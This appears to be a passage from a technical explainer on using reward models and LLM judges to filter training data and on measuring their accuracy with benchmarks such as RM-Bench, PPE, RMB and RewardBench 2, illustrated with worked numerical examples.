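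*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes how a team building a small judge used a reward model to filter four of its largest training datasets. To measure the effect, the team trained models on equal-sized subsets, such as 20,000 examples picked by the reward model and 20,000 picked at random, and tested them on held-out judging tasks. Filtering helped greatly with some datasets and much less with others, so the team set a separate cut-off for each dataset and used training runs to decide whether to include it.

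Other results vary just as much. *ToolRM* (2025) used a reward model built for software tool calls to select the top-scoring half of a 16,000-example dataset. Training on that half gave an average accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 58.4% for a random half and 61.0% for the full dataset. *FineVision* (2025) found that, for models that read images and text, filtering by a prompted judge's quality scores generally didn't improve on the unfiltered data.

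An average score can also rise while scores on individual tests fall. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a strict quality filter removed 37.5% of the examples that a looser filter had kept, and the mean score over six tests rose from 68.0 to 68.8. The score on one reasoning test rose by 3.5 points, but the mathematics score fell by 2.2.

### Training on the best of several answers

Rejection sampling avoids comparing different prompts, but the gain can be small. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues generated five answers to each instruction and trained two small models on the highest-scoring answers, the lowest-scoring ones or ordinary samples. Compared with ordinary samples, the highest-scoring answers raised average results on two chat tests by 0.2 and 0.7 points, while the lowest-scoring answers lowered them by 1.7 and 1.6. The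 reward model was apparently more useful for avoiding bad answers than for finding exceptional ones.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers often filter web text with a classifier trained to recognise a high-quality collection. The filter can improve the model, but not because the text it keeps resembles that collection. Training on the filtered text can even produce a better model than training on the high-quality collection.

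When answers can be graded as right or wrong, keeping only the correct ones shifts the dataset towards easy problems. With eight independent attempts, a problem the generator solves half the time has a 99.6% chance of entering the dataset, but one it solves 2% of the time has a 15% chance. If the developer keeps every correct solution, the easier problem also supplies 25 times as many examples on average.

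*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) measured this loss on 32,737 problems that a mathematics model had solved at most once in four attempts. Eight more attempts per problem produced a correct solution for 23.75% of them. Injecting random embeddings to make the attempts more varied raised the share to 49.68%, and a model trained on the larger collection scored 1.66 points higher.

Keeping too few correct answers can make a model's output less varied. *MusaCoder* (2026) reports that training on one passing program per task cut the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, to about a tenth of its previous level. Later reinforcement learning would then have had few different programs to explore, so the developers switched to a filter that preserved diversity.

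Failed attempts can also contain useful work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on attempts to fix software issues. The share of issues it solved improved by 2.4% when they discarded all the failed attempts, and by 3.7% when they kept them but used a judge to exclude the faulty steps from what the agent learned to imitate.

### Comparing whole datasets

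The 2024 study by Xu and colleagues also tested whether an average score can rank datasets. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions, which gave 20 candidate datasets, and trained five small models on each dataset. The rank correlation between a dataset's average score and the results of the models trained on it was 0.57, 0.80 or 0.87, depending on the reward model. Because GPT-4 models judged the results, part of this correlation may reflect preferences that the judges and reward models share.

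Some datasets scored well but taught poorly, and Xu and colleagues suspected that their answers were too unfamiliar to the model being trained. They adjusted the average reward $r$ for this:

$$\frac{r}{1+3L}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, measured on the dataset's answers, of the model to be trained. It is higher when the answers are less familiar to that model. The adjustment raised the best correlation only from 0.87 to 0.89. Its ranking of datasets also depends on where the reward model's zero lies. A dataset with a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5 gets an adjusted score of 4.0, so it ranks above one with a reward of 12 and a loss of 0.7, which gets 3.9. If we subtract 5 from both rewards, the second dataset ranks higher, with 2.3 against 2.0.

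Fit matters more clearly in mathematics. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five models on solutions from 11 others. One 7-billion-parameter model scored about 47% after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which itself scored 91% on the tests. The same model scored 52% when trained on solutions from Qwen-3-8B, which is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and scored 82.5%.

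Their own measure favors solutions that the learner wouldn't usually write but whose tokens still rank high among its predictions. It divides the tokens' average rank by their average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and a lower ratio is better. A token ranked second with a probability of 10% has a ratio of 2/2.3, or 0.87, while one ranked fiftieth with a probability of 0.1% has a ratio of 50/6.9, or 7.2. Across the five learners, the measure's rank correlation with results after training averaged 0.86.

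### Estimating usefulness directly

If the developer knows the target task, they can estimate how much each dataset will help with it. *DATAPROPHET* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on each of 14 image-and-text datasets and tested it on all 14 tasks. Intuition was a poor guide to which tasks a dataset would help most. Training on one dataset about reading text in images improved results on another such dataset by 17.9%, but on a geometry dataset by 21.7%.

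Their formula predicts these effects without any training. It multiplies together how similar the dataset's questions, answers and images are to those of the target task, how varied its questions are, and its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its answers. The predicted and actual rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.86, so they put about 93% of pairs in the same order. Without perplexity, the correlation fell to 0.49.

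Qi and colleagues then used the predictions to decide how many examples to take from each dataset, with a fixed total of 280,000. Average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 67.6% when taking equal numbers from each. When they selected individual examples from a pool of synthetic data, average accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 55.1% for random selection. However, they developed the formula on the same 14 datasets, so it may work less well on new ones.

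Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, estimate usefulness during training instead. Their method, FROST, adds synthetic examples to real data and uses gradients, which show how a model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. The usefulness of synthetic example $i$ is

$$u_i=\hat R\cdot g_i$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\hat R$ is a running average of the gradients from real data. With only two parameters, suppose $\hat R$ is (2, 1). An example with gradient (1, 1) gets 2 + 1 = 3, so learning from it should also reduce the error on real data. One with gradient (−1, 1) gets −2 + 1 = −1 and should increase that error.

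FROST keeps a whole batch of synthetic examples if the batch's average usefulness is moderate compared with recent batches. In other batches it removes individual examples with unusually low or high values. It dropped 20% to 26% of the synthetic data in the public tests below, and the random selections dropped the same share:

| Task and source of synthetic data | Real data only | All synthetic data added | Random selection added | FROST selection added |
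|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, FLUX | 76.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Image classification, SANA | 76.0% | 79.3% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Image classification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76.0% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| Database queries, SynSQL | 57.1% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% |

FROST beat random selection every time, but only by 0.4 to 1.6 points. It made more difference in an advertising system at Meta, where the synthetic data was noisy. Adding all the synthetic data raised the prediction error by 0.211%, while adding only the data FROST selected lowered the error by 0.096%.

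Moderately useful examples by this measure were better to train on than the most useful ones. Wu and colleagues continued training from the same saved image model, using batches with either high or moderate usefulness. The model trained on the high-usefulness batches reached a higher accuracy early on, but after 30 steps it was at 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for the one trained on the moderate batches. A gradient predicts the effect of one small step, and that prediction becomes unreliable as the model changes.

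Such methods can still include a quality score. *Data-DPO* (2026) combines a quality score with diversity and a prediction of what the target model will learn from. The method beat random selection by 5 to 10 points on a measure of relative performance, even with a different quality scorer.

### Testing a choice of data

The scores of the selected examples can't show whether the selection worked, because the winner's curse inflates them. The developer should train the same starting model on the selected subset and on a random subset of equal size, then test both resulting models on held-out real tasks. The sizes must match because a larger dataset may produce a better model just by being larger. A third run on the full dataset, as in the tool-calling experiment, shows whether selection was worthwhile at all. The test shouldn't rely on the scoring model used to select the data, because a generator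 can learn that model's biases from the selected examples.

One training run per dataset is rarely enough. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a rejection-sampling recipe that scored 42.9% on hard problems with one random seed and 37.0% with another. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8, so a 3-point gain could easily be luck. Averaging five runs per dataset reduces that to about 1.3. The random subset should also be redrawn for each run.

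For pretraining, full-sized test runs cost too much, so developers train small models on each candidate dataset and assume the ranking will carry over to large models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) checks this assumption on 25 datasets by measuring the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. It notes that small models' benchmark results are often noisy or no better than chance.

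Training settings can also change which dataset scores best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, reversed the ranking of two versions of a web dataset. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so using the same one for all can favour the wrong dataset. Tuning the rate separately for each dataset takes a lot of compute, but a very low rate worked almost as well. At that rate, a 125-million-parameter model's ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset.

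## How is a scoring model's accuracy measured?

A developer can test a scoring model on candidates whose quality is already known. A scoring model that does well on one measure of accuracy can do badly on another. In this invented example, two prompts have four answers each. People have marked each answer out of 10, and two scoring models, P and Q, have scored it.

| Prompt | Answer | Human mark | Score from P | Score from Q |
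|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | b | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | c | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | d | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | e | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | f | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | g | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | h | 1 | −1 | −1 |

P leads on three of these measures and Q on the other three:

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 87.5% |
| Best-of-4 accuracy | 100% | 25% |
| Average mark of the chosen answer | 6.5 | 5.75 |
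| Rank correlation within a prompt | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Correlation over all prompts | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +32 points | −4 points |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. The two prompts have six pairs each, or 12 in all. P gets 6 right. Q gets 10 right, reverses a and b, and ties e and f. Counting the tie as half right gives Q 87.5%, counting it as an error gives 83%, and leaving it out gives 91%. Two published accuracies are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same rule for ties. For judges, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) averages the results from both orders of each pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get 50%.

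Best-of-K accuracy is the share of prompts on which the highest-scoring of K candidates is actually the best. P picks a and e, which are both correct. Q picks b on the first prompt and must choose at random between e and f on the second, so it averages 25%, the same as guessing. But this measure gives no credit for picking the second-best candidate. The average mark of Q's choices is 5.75, halfway between a random pick (5) and a perfect one (6.5).

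Rank correlation within a prompt, calculated here with Spearman's formula, compares the whole order of the answers. P does poorly because it reverses the order of everything below the top answer. A developer who wanted to discard the worst answer to each prompt would discard the second best by using P and the actual worst by using Q.

The correlation over all prompts depends on two abilities, telling good answers from bad ones and telling which prompts tend to get good answers. P scores answers to prompt 1 higher than answers to prompt 2, as people do, while Q does the opposite. This difference between P and Q matters only when scores are compared across prompts, as when a dataset is filtered with a single cut-off.

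Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes calibration error as the gap between the probability a reward model implies and how often people have that preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, P is on average 82% confident in the answers it prefers but right only half the time. Q is 83% confident and right 87.5% of the time. A real test would use thousands of pairs, group them by predicted probability, and check that favourites given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time. Halving all of P's scores would cut its average confidence to 69% without changing any other row of the table. Calibration therefore doesn't affect which candidate comes first, but it does affect systems that compare a score with a threshold or weigh it against cost.

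### Who decides which answer is better

Every measure needs labels, and the usual source is human preference. Human votes reflect whatever readers notice, including tone and clarity, but not the errors they overlook. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several labelling methods with careful human labels, for which annotators could use search engines, run code and consult language models. People without language-model tools agreed with those labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models without human guidance agreed on 75% and 63%.

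When experts agree on the answer to a question, a test can use correctness instead. This removes differences of taste, but it ignores the quality of the explanation and counts lucky guesses as correct. To limit lucky guesses, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) generally dropped prompts that a generator answered correctly less than 10% of the time. A program can also check an answer, such as by running unit tests or counting words. The results are consistent, but they cover only what someone thought to check, and code that passes every test may still be unreadable.

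The cheapest way to label responses to open-ended tasks is to have another model judge them, but that model's mistakes are then treated as correct answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to grade all the responses in its test. When people compared 200 of the resulting pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

All these methods usually produce one label for everybody. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that tests that use such labels don't show whether a scoring model captures different users' preferences.

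### How much people disagree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The people who labelled its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. A scoring model's accuracy can exceed such agreement rates, though developers often treat them as the upper limit.

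Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A scoring model that always chooses A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. If every pair in a test were equally contested, an agreement rate of $A$ between two people would imply a ceiling of

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

for predicting one person's choices. InstructGPT's 72.6% gives a ceiling of 84%. At the other extreme, people might all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. The ceiling would then be 72.6% itself, because nobody can predict an even split. Real tests fall somewhere in between.

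Newer measurements vary with the task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. The 2024 version of *RMB* reports the agreement between its annotators, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure for Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The last column is derived from the two extremes above.

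| Comparisons | Agreement between people | Ceiling for predicting one person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77.3% | 77% to 87% |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 71% to 83% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 70% to 82% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 86% to 92% |
| Anthropic's dataset | about 63% | 63% to 75% |

The study of research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. That is probably too generous, because the remaining gap could be anywhere from 6 to 17 points. *TripScore* (2025) corrects for noise in a similar way when evaluating travel plans. Its scoring model agreed with individual people 60.3% of the time, which corresponds to picking the correct verdict 68.9% of the time if all comparisons are equally hard.

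Combining several people's votes makes labels more reliable and raises the accuracy a scoring model can reach. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller. In *TASTE* (2026), five raters judged each pair of graphic designs, and the average rater agreed with the majority 74.1% of the time. A scoring model can exceed that figure by being more consistent than a typical rater. But the majority label in a 3–2 split is close to random, so *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on its data as a likely sign of leaked test data or faulty labels.

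Some disagreement among raters reflects real differences in what people want, which a single correct label hides. Wang and colleagues examined a dataset in which several people rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43% of responses, and 24% of responses had both low and high ratings.

### Three public tests

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from substance. In one example, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48 and a version with one crucial word wrong 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

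The test has about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each has a right and a wrong answer, nearly all written by GPT-4o, so a scoring model can't succeed by recognising the better generator. For mathematics and code, the team sampled many solutions and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. For chat, they induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors, which people then checked. GPT-4o also rewrote every answer in other styles, giving three versions of each and nine comparisons per prompt:

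| | Wrong answer is concise | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer is concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer is detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer is detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A scoring model that used only length and formatting would get every easy comparison right, every hard one wrong and half of the normal ones right. The best model at launch, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard mathematics it scored 28.4%, far below chance. The gap between a model's easy and hard scores is a better sign of style bias than its hard score alone. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons but 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests that it gave higher scores to short, plain answers.

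Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the test by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first uses 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes, in which 6,120 people chose between answers from 20 generators. It leaves out ties, so it doesn't test whether a scoring model can recognise equally good answers. RewardBench 2, a newer test, has a separate category for ties. The second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, each with 32 answers from one generator. Programs check the answers, and the test measures both pairwise accuracy and how good the top-scoring answer is as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32.

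At launch, a group of judges got the best result on the votes, 68.6%. The best average on pairs of correct and incorrect answers was 69%, while a baseline that used only length got 46%. The order of the judges also depended on the measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 62.6% of votes with one set of instructions, and Llama 3.1 70B matched 65.3% with another. But when Frick and colleagues used the verdicts to rank the 20 generators, Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, and Llama's had a correlation of 0.86. Gemini's errors were probably spread more evenly across the generators, so more of them cancelled out.

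RMB tests whether a scoring model can pick the best of several responses. Zhou and colleagues took about 3,200 prompts, mostly from real conversations, covering 37 situations that call for help and 12 that involve possible harm. Fourteen generators answered the prompts. GPT-4 listed five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then graded the responses on a five-point scale. The researchers used the grades to form more than 18,000 pairs of responses, and lists that each contain one winner and at least two losers. A scoring model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting each comparison right, it would pass a list with three losers about 51% of the time.

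Scores were on average 17.5% lower on lists than on pairs, and the order of the models changed. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Mistral Large on pairs (76.4% to 72.5%) but lower on lists (51.8% to 58.3%). Models that judged helpfulness well tended to be worse at judging harmlessness, with a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings among the top ten. In their 2025 survey of reasoning tasks, Liu and colleagues also favour best-of-N measures, arguing that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to performance in use.

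Scores have risen a great deal since these tests appeared. The strongest version of Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from July 2025, scored 93.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and achieved these overall results:

| Test | Best score at launch | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, average | 70.1% | 96.0% |
| PPE, human votes | 68.6% | 79.8% |
| PPE, correctness | 69% | 87.2% |
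| RMB, overall | 73.8% | 89.3% |

*Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a 27-billion-parameter language model as a judge, scored 91.5% on RM-Bench. RM-Bench is now nearly saturated, so it no longer distinguishes well between the leading scoring models. Scores on the PPE votes may also be close to the highest achievable accuracy, but each pair has only one vote, so nobody can calculate that limit from the test's own data.

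### What can inflate a score

As in the 2023 image tests, easy pairs can hide the differences that matter. Suppose one scoring model gets 98% of easy pairs and 55% of close ones right, and another gets 94% and 70%. If 80% of the test pairs are easy, their overall accuracies are 89.4% and 89.2%. The first appears slightly better, although the second is far better at the close decisions that best-of-N often requires. The choice of pairs can also change a model's accuracy without any change to the model. When Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs on which their reward model was least certain, its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately for clear and contested pairs, which keeps results on the easy pairs from hiding differences on the close ones.

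Another danger is that a scoring model may have trained on the same prompts used to test it, or even the same answers. RM-Bench takes its mathematics and code prompts from older public tests, as does the correctness part of PPE. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a popular training set of about 80,000 pairs whose developers had to remove 4,957 that overlapped with RewardBench, the first major test of reward models. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test prompt. A stricter check, which also covered responses and shorter runs, found no further contamination.

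Cleaning the comparison data may not be enough, because developers build scoring models on language models that were already trained on much of the web. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few examples from each of 20 tests, and some of the models reproduced other questions and answers from those tests in full. The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked example marked wrong, which gives a cautious, lower figure. New data is a better remedy when available, and Frick and colleagues note that they can replace PPE's votes with new ones at any time.

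A scoring model can also score high because it resembles the source of the test's labels. GPT-4 labelled RMB, and GPT-4o ranked first on it at launch. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained partly on labels from a group of language models that included GPT-4o, so some of its gain on RMB may come from learning the GPT-4 family's preferences. If a scoring model matches 89% of labels, and those labels match people's choices on 75% of pairs, the model could agree with people on anywhere from 64% to 86% of pairs. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tries to limit a related problem by excluding reward models known to have trained on data similar to its test. Human labels carry the same risk. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that evaluating a model with the people who labelled its training data shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them.

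Even a clean general test may not cover the intended use. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations. The standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama had outscored all the Qwen-based models in the same series on seven general tests. On counselling, it picked the better of two responses 73% of the time and the best of several 46% of the time. All four Qwen-based models, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, did better on both measures.

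## Do scoring models that pass the tests make better choices?

A test helps a developer choose a scoring model only if the models that do well on it also make better choices in use. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and checked whether its scores predict better choices. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real chatbot conversations that earlier tests had not used. They also made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 common benchmarks for language models, since a reward model might otherwise seem to predict results on a benchmark just because it had already seen the same prompts.

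In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The last two columns compare a leading reward model, the standard 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, with a general language model used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
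| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the wrong result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | It helps when it should refuse, or the reverse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different request | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | It isn't one of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

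Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scoring model should put every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown would meet both conditions. If red scored 5.0, the order would still be correct, but the gap between red and green, which are equally good answers, would be larger than the gap between green and brown.

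Leading models on the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. *Skill-RM* reported a score of 85.0 on the new test in June 2026, or 86.0 when the judge also received material such as reference answers for individual prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* database entry covers 188 systems and marks the test as not saturated, meaning that top scores still have room to improve.

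Some published scores aren't comparable with these. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way choice into three pairs, which are easier to get right, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain.

The average can also hide large differences between domains. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge that applied learned checklists beat a Skywork reward model 81.9 to 64.1 on precise instructions but lost 72.4 to 96.7 on safety. Each domain counts equally towards the average however many prompts it has, so one precise-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. For a developer whose product mostly follows formatting rules, the precise-instruction score is a better first check than the average.

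### How well the test predicts selection

To see whether RewardBench 2 scores predict good choices, Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter generator write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and chat. They had each of 113 reward models choose among the same answers. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average performance of the answers it chose.

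Factuality scores were the best single predictor. Mathematics scores were especially good at predicting choices in mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven benchmarks measures those skills directly.

A correlation of 0.87 is strong, but it comes from reward models of very different quality, including many that Malik and colleagues trained. A developer usually compares only a few of the best. If those models' scores varied a third as much, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would fall to about 0.51. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out weak reward models than for choosing between two strong ones.

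*Skill-RM* shows that the ranking of two scoring models can reverse on a narrower task. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 81.1 for a plain judge based on Qwen3.5-27B. On IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring model can rank answers by how well they follow instructions, the judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.41 with the correct ones, compared with 0.13 for Skywork's.

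A better scoring model also doesn't help if the candidates leave no room for improvement. Skill-RM scored about 4 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the same language model used as a plain judge. When both chose among ten answers to school arithmetic problems, they scored 97.8% and 97.7%, and always choosing the best answer would have scored 97.9%. The gains were clearest on an instruction-following test and one of two coding tests.

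### Judges that can tell prompts apart but not answers

Developers often check a judge another way, by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026), Eddie Landesberg showed that a judge can have a respectable correlation and still be almost useless for picking the best answer to a prompt. A judge can reach that correlation just by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers.

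In this invented example, two judges score four answers to each of two customer questions:

| Question | True value of the four answers | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting a password | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 80, 60, 50, 40 |
| Disputing a bill | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 80, 60, 50, 40 |

Judge 1's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true value, and Judge 2's have a correlation of only 0.29. But Judge 1 gives all the answers to a question the same score, so its choices are random and are worth 0.59 on average. Judge 2 always picks the best answer, which raises the average to 0.73, the highest possible.

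Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate responses: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored each candidate from 0 to 100, and a stored reference score stood in for the candidate's true value.

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across the dataset. The correlation was 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. GPT-5 picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and captured 21.0% of the possible gain over a random choice.

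The published figures make it possible to work out how much of the 0.47 came from ranking answers. If $b$ is the share of each score's variance that lies between prompts, the correlation across the dataset is

$$r=\sqrt{b_{\text{judge}}\,b_{\text{ref}}}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-b_{\text{judge}})(1-b_{\text{ref}})}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The correlation of 0.27 within prompts therefore contributed √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. A judge with no ability to rank answers to the same prompt would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

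Ties made the choices worse. Although GPT-5 could use any score from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 values. It gave both members of a pair the same score 67% of the time, and two or more candidates almost always tied for the top score. When it gave different scores to two candidates whose reference scores differed, it put them in the right order 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as coin flips lowers that to 55.2%.

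Five other judges scored candidates for 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across the dataset | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, the share of the possible gain is close to the correlation within prompts, as the formula for best-of-N gain predicts. When measured across the whole dataset, every judge looked better at choosing than it was.

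Results depend as much on the candidates as on the measure. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's correlation across the dataset rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. In a separate experiment, a judge's scores captured 86.7% of the possible gain on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts but only 31.8% on mathematics problems with four candidates each. Many of RewardBench 2's wrong answers come from models told to make a mistake, so they may be easier to reject than a generator's ordinary mistakes.

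Asking the judge to compare answers directly, instead of scoring each one separately, helped a great deal with two candidates, but the evidence for four is mixed. In a test on 3,741 prompts where the judge compared only some of the pairs, direct comparison captured 51.3% of the possible gain, while separate scoring captured 20.7%. In smaller tests that compared every pair, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring, by 14 points with GPT-4.1 mini (only 100 prompts) and 11 points with GPT-5 (only 40).

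Another way to break ties is to score each answer several times and average the scores. In a trial with 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two candidates when they were close gave 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 judgements per prompt instead of 20.

For a judge that will choose among answers, Landesberg recommends an audit that reports four things:

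1. the correlation within prompts, alongside the one across the dataset
2. how often candidates tie
3. how often the judge picks the best candidate
4. the share of the possible gain that its choices capture

The audit should use candidates like those the product will generate, in the same number and with the same judging format. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, but this threshold is rough. In the same guide, Landesberg also says that a correlation of 0.17 should capture 25% of the possible gain, yet GPT-5 captured 21% with a correlation of 0.27.

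None of this rules out correlation across a dataset for comparing whole models, where errors on individual answers can average out.

### Why training asks more of a score

Reward models also supply the scores for reinforcement learning, where test results are much less predictive. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter generator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. A version trained directly on preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

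Very weak reward models gave worse results, but the benefit of a higher RewardBench 2 score soon levelled off. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced generators about as good as the one trained directly on preferences.

Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Performance dropped most when the reward model and the generator had different origins. For example, reward models that started from Llama 3.1 Instruct did poorly when the generator was Tulu 3, even though both descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Performance also fell when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning. Changing a training setting didn't close the gap, and scores on other reward model tests didn't predict the results any better.

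Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own generator's family, instead of downloading the reward model itself. For best-of-N, they consider the test a reasonable guide to choosing an existing reward model.

Selection and training use scores differently. Best-of-N needs the right candidate to come first, and the size of its lead is irrelevant. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples outputs and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. In a simplified setting where the generator learns about each output separately, the push on output $y$ is

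$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)$$

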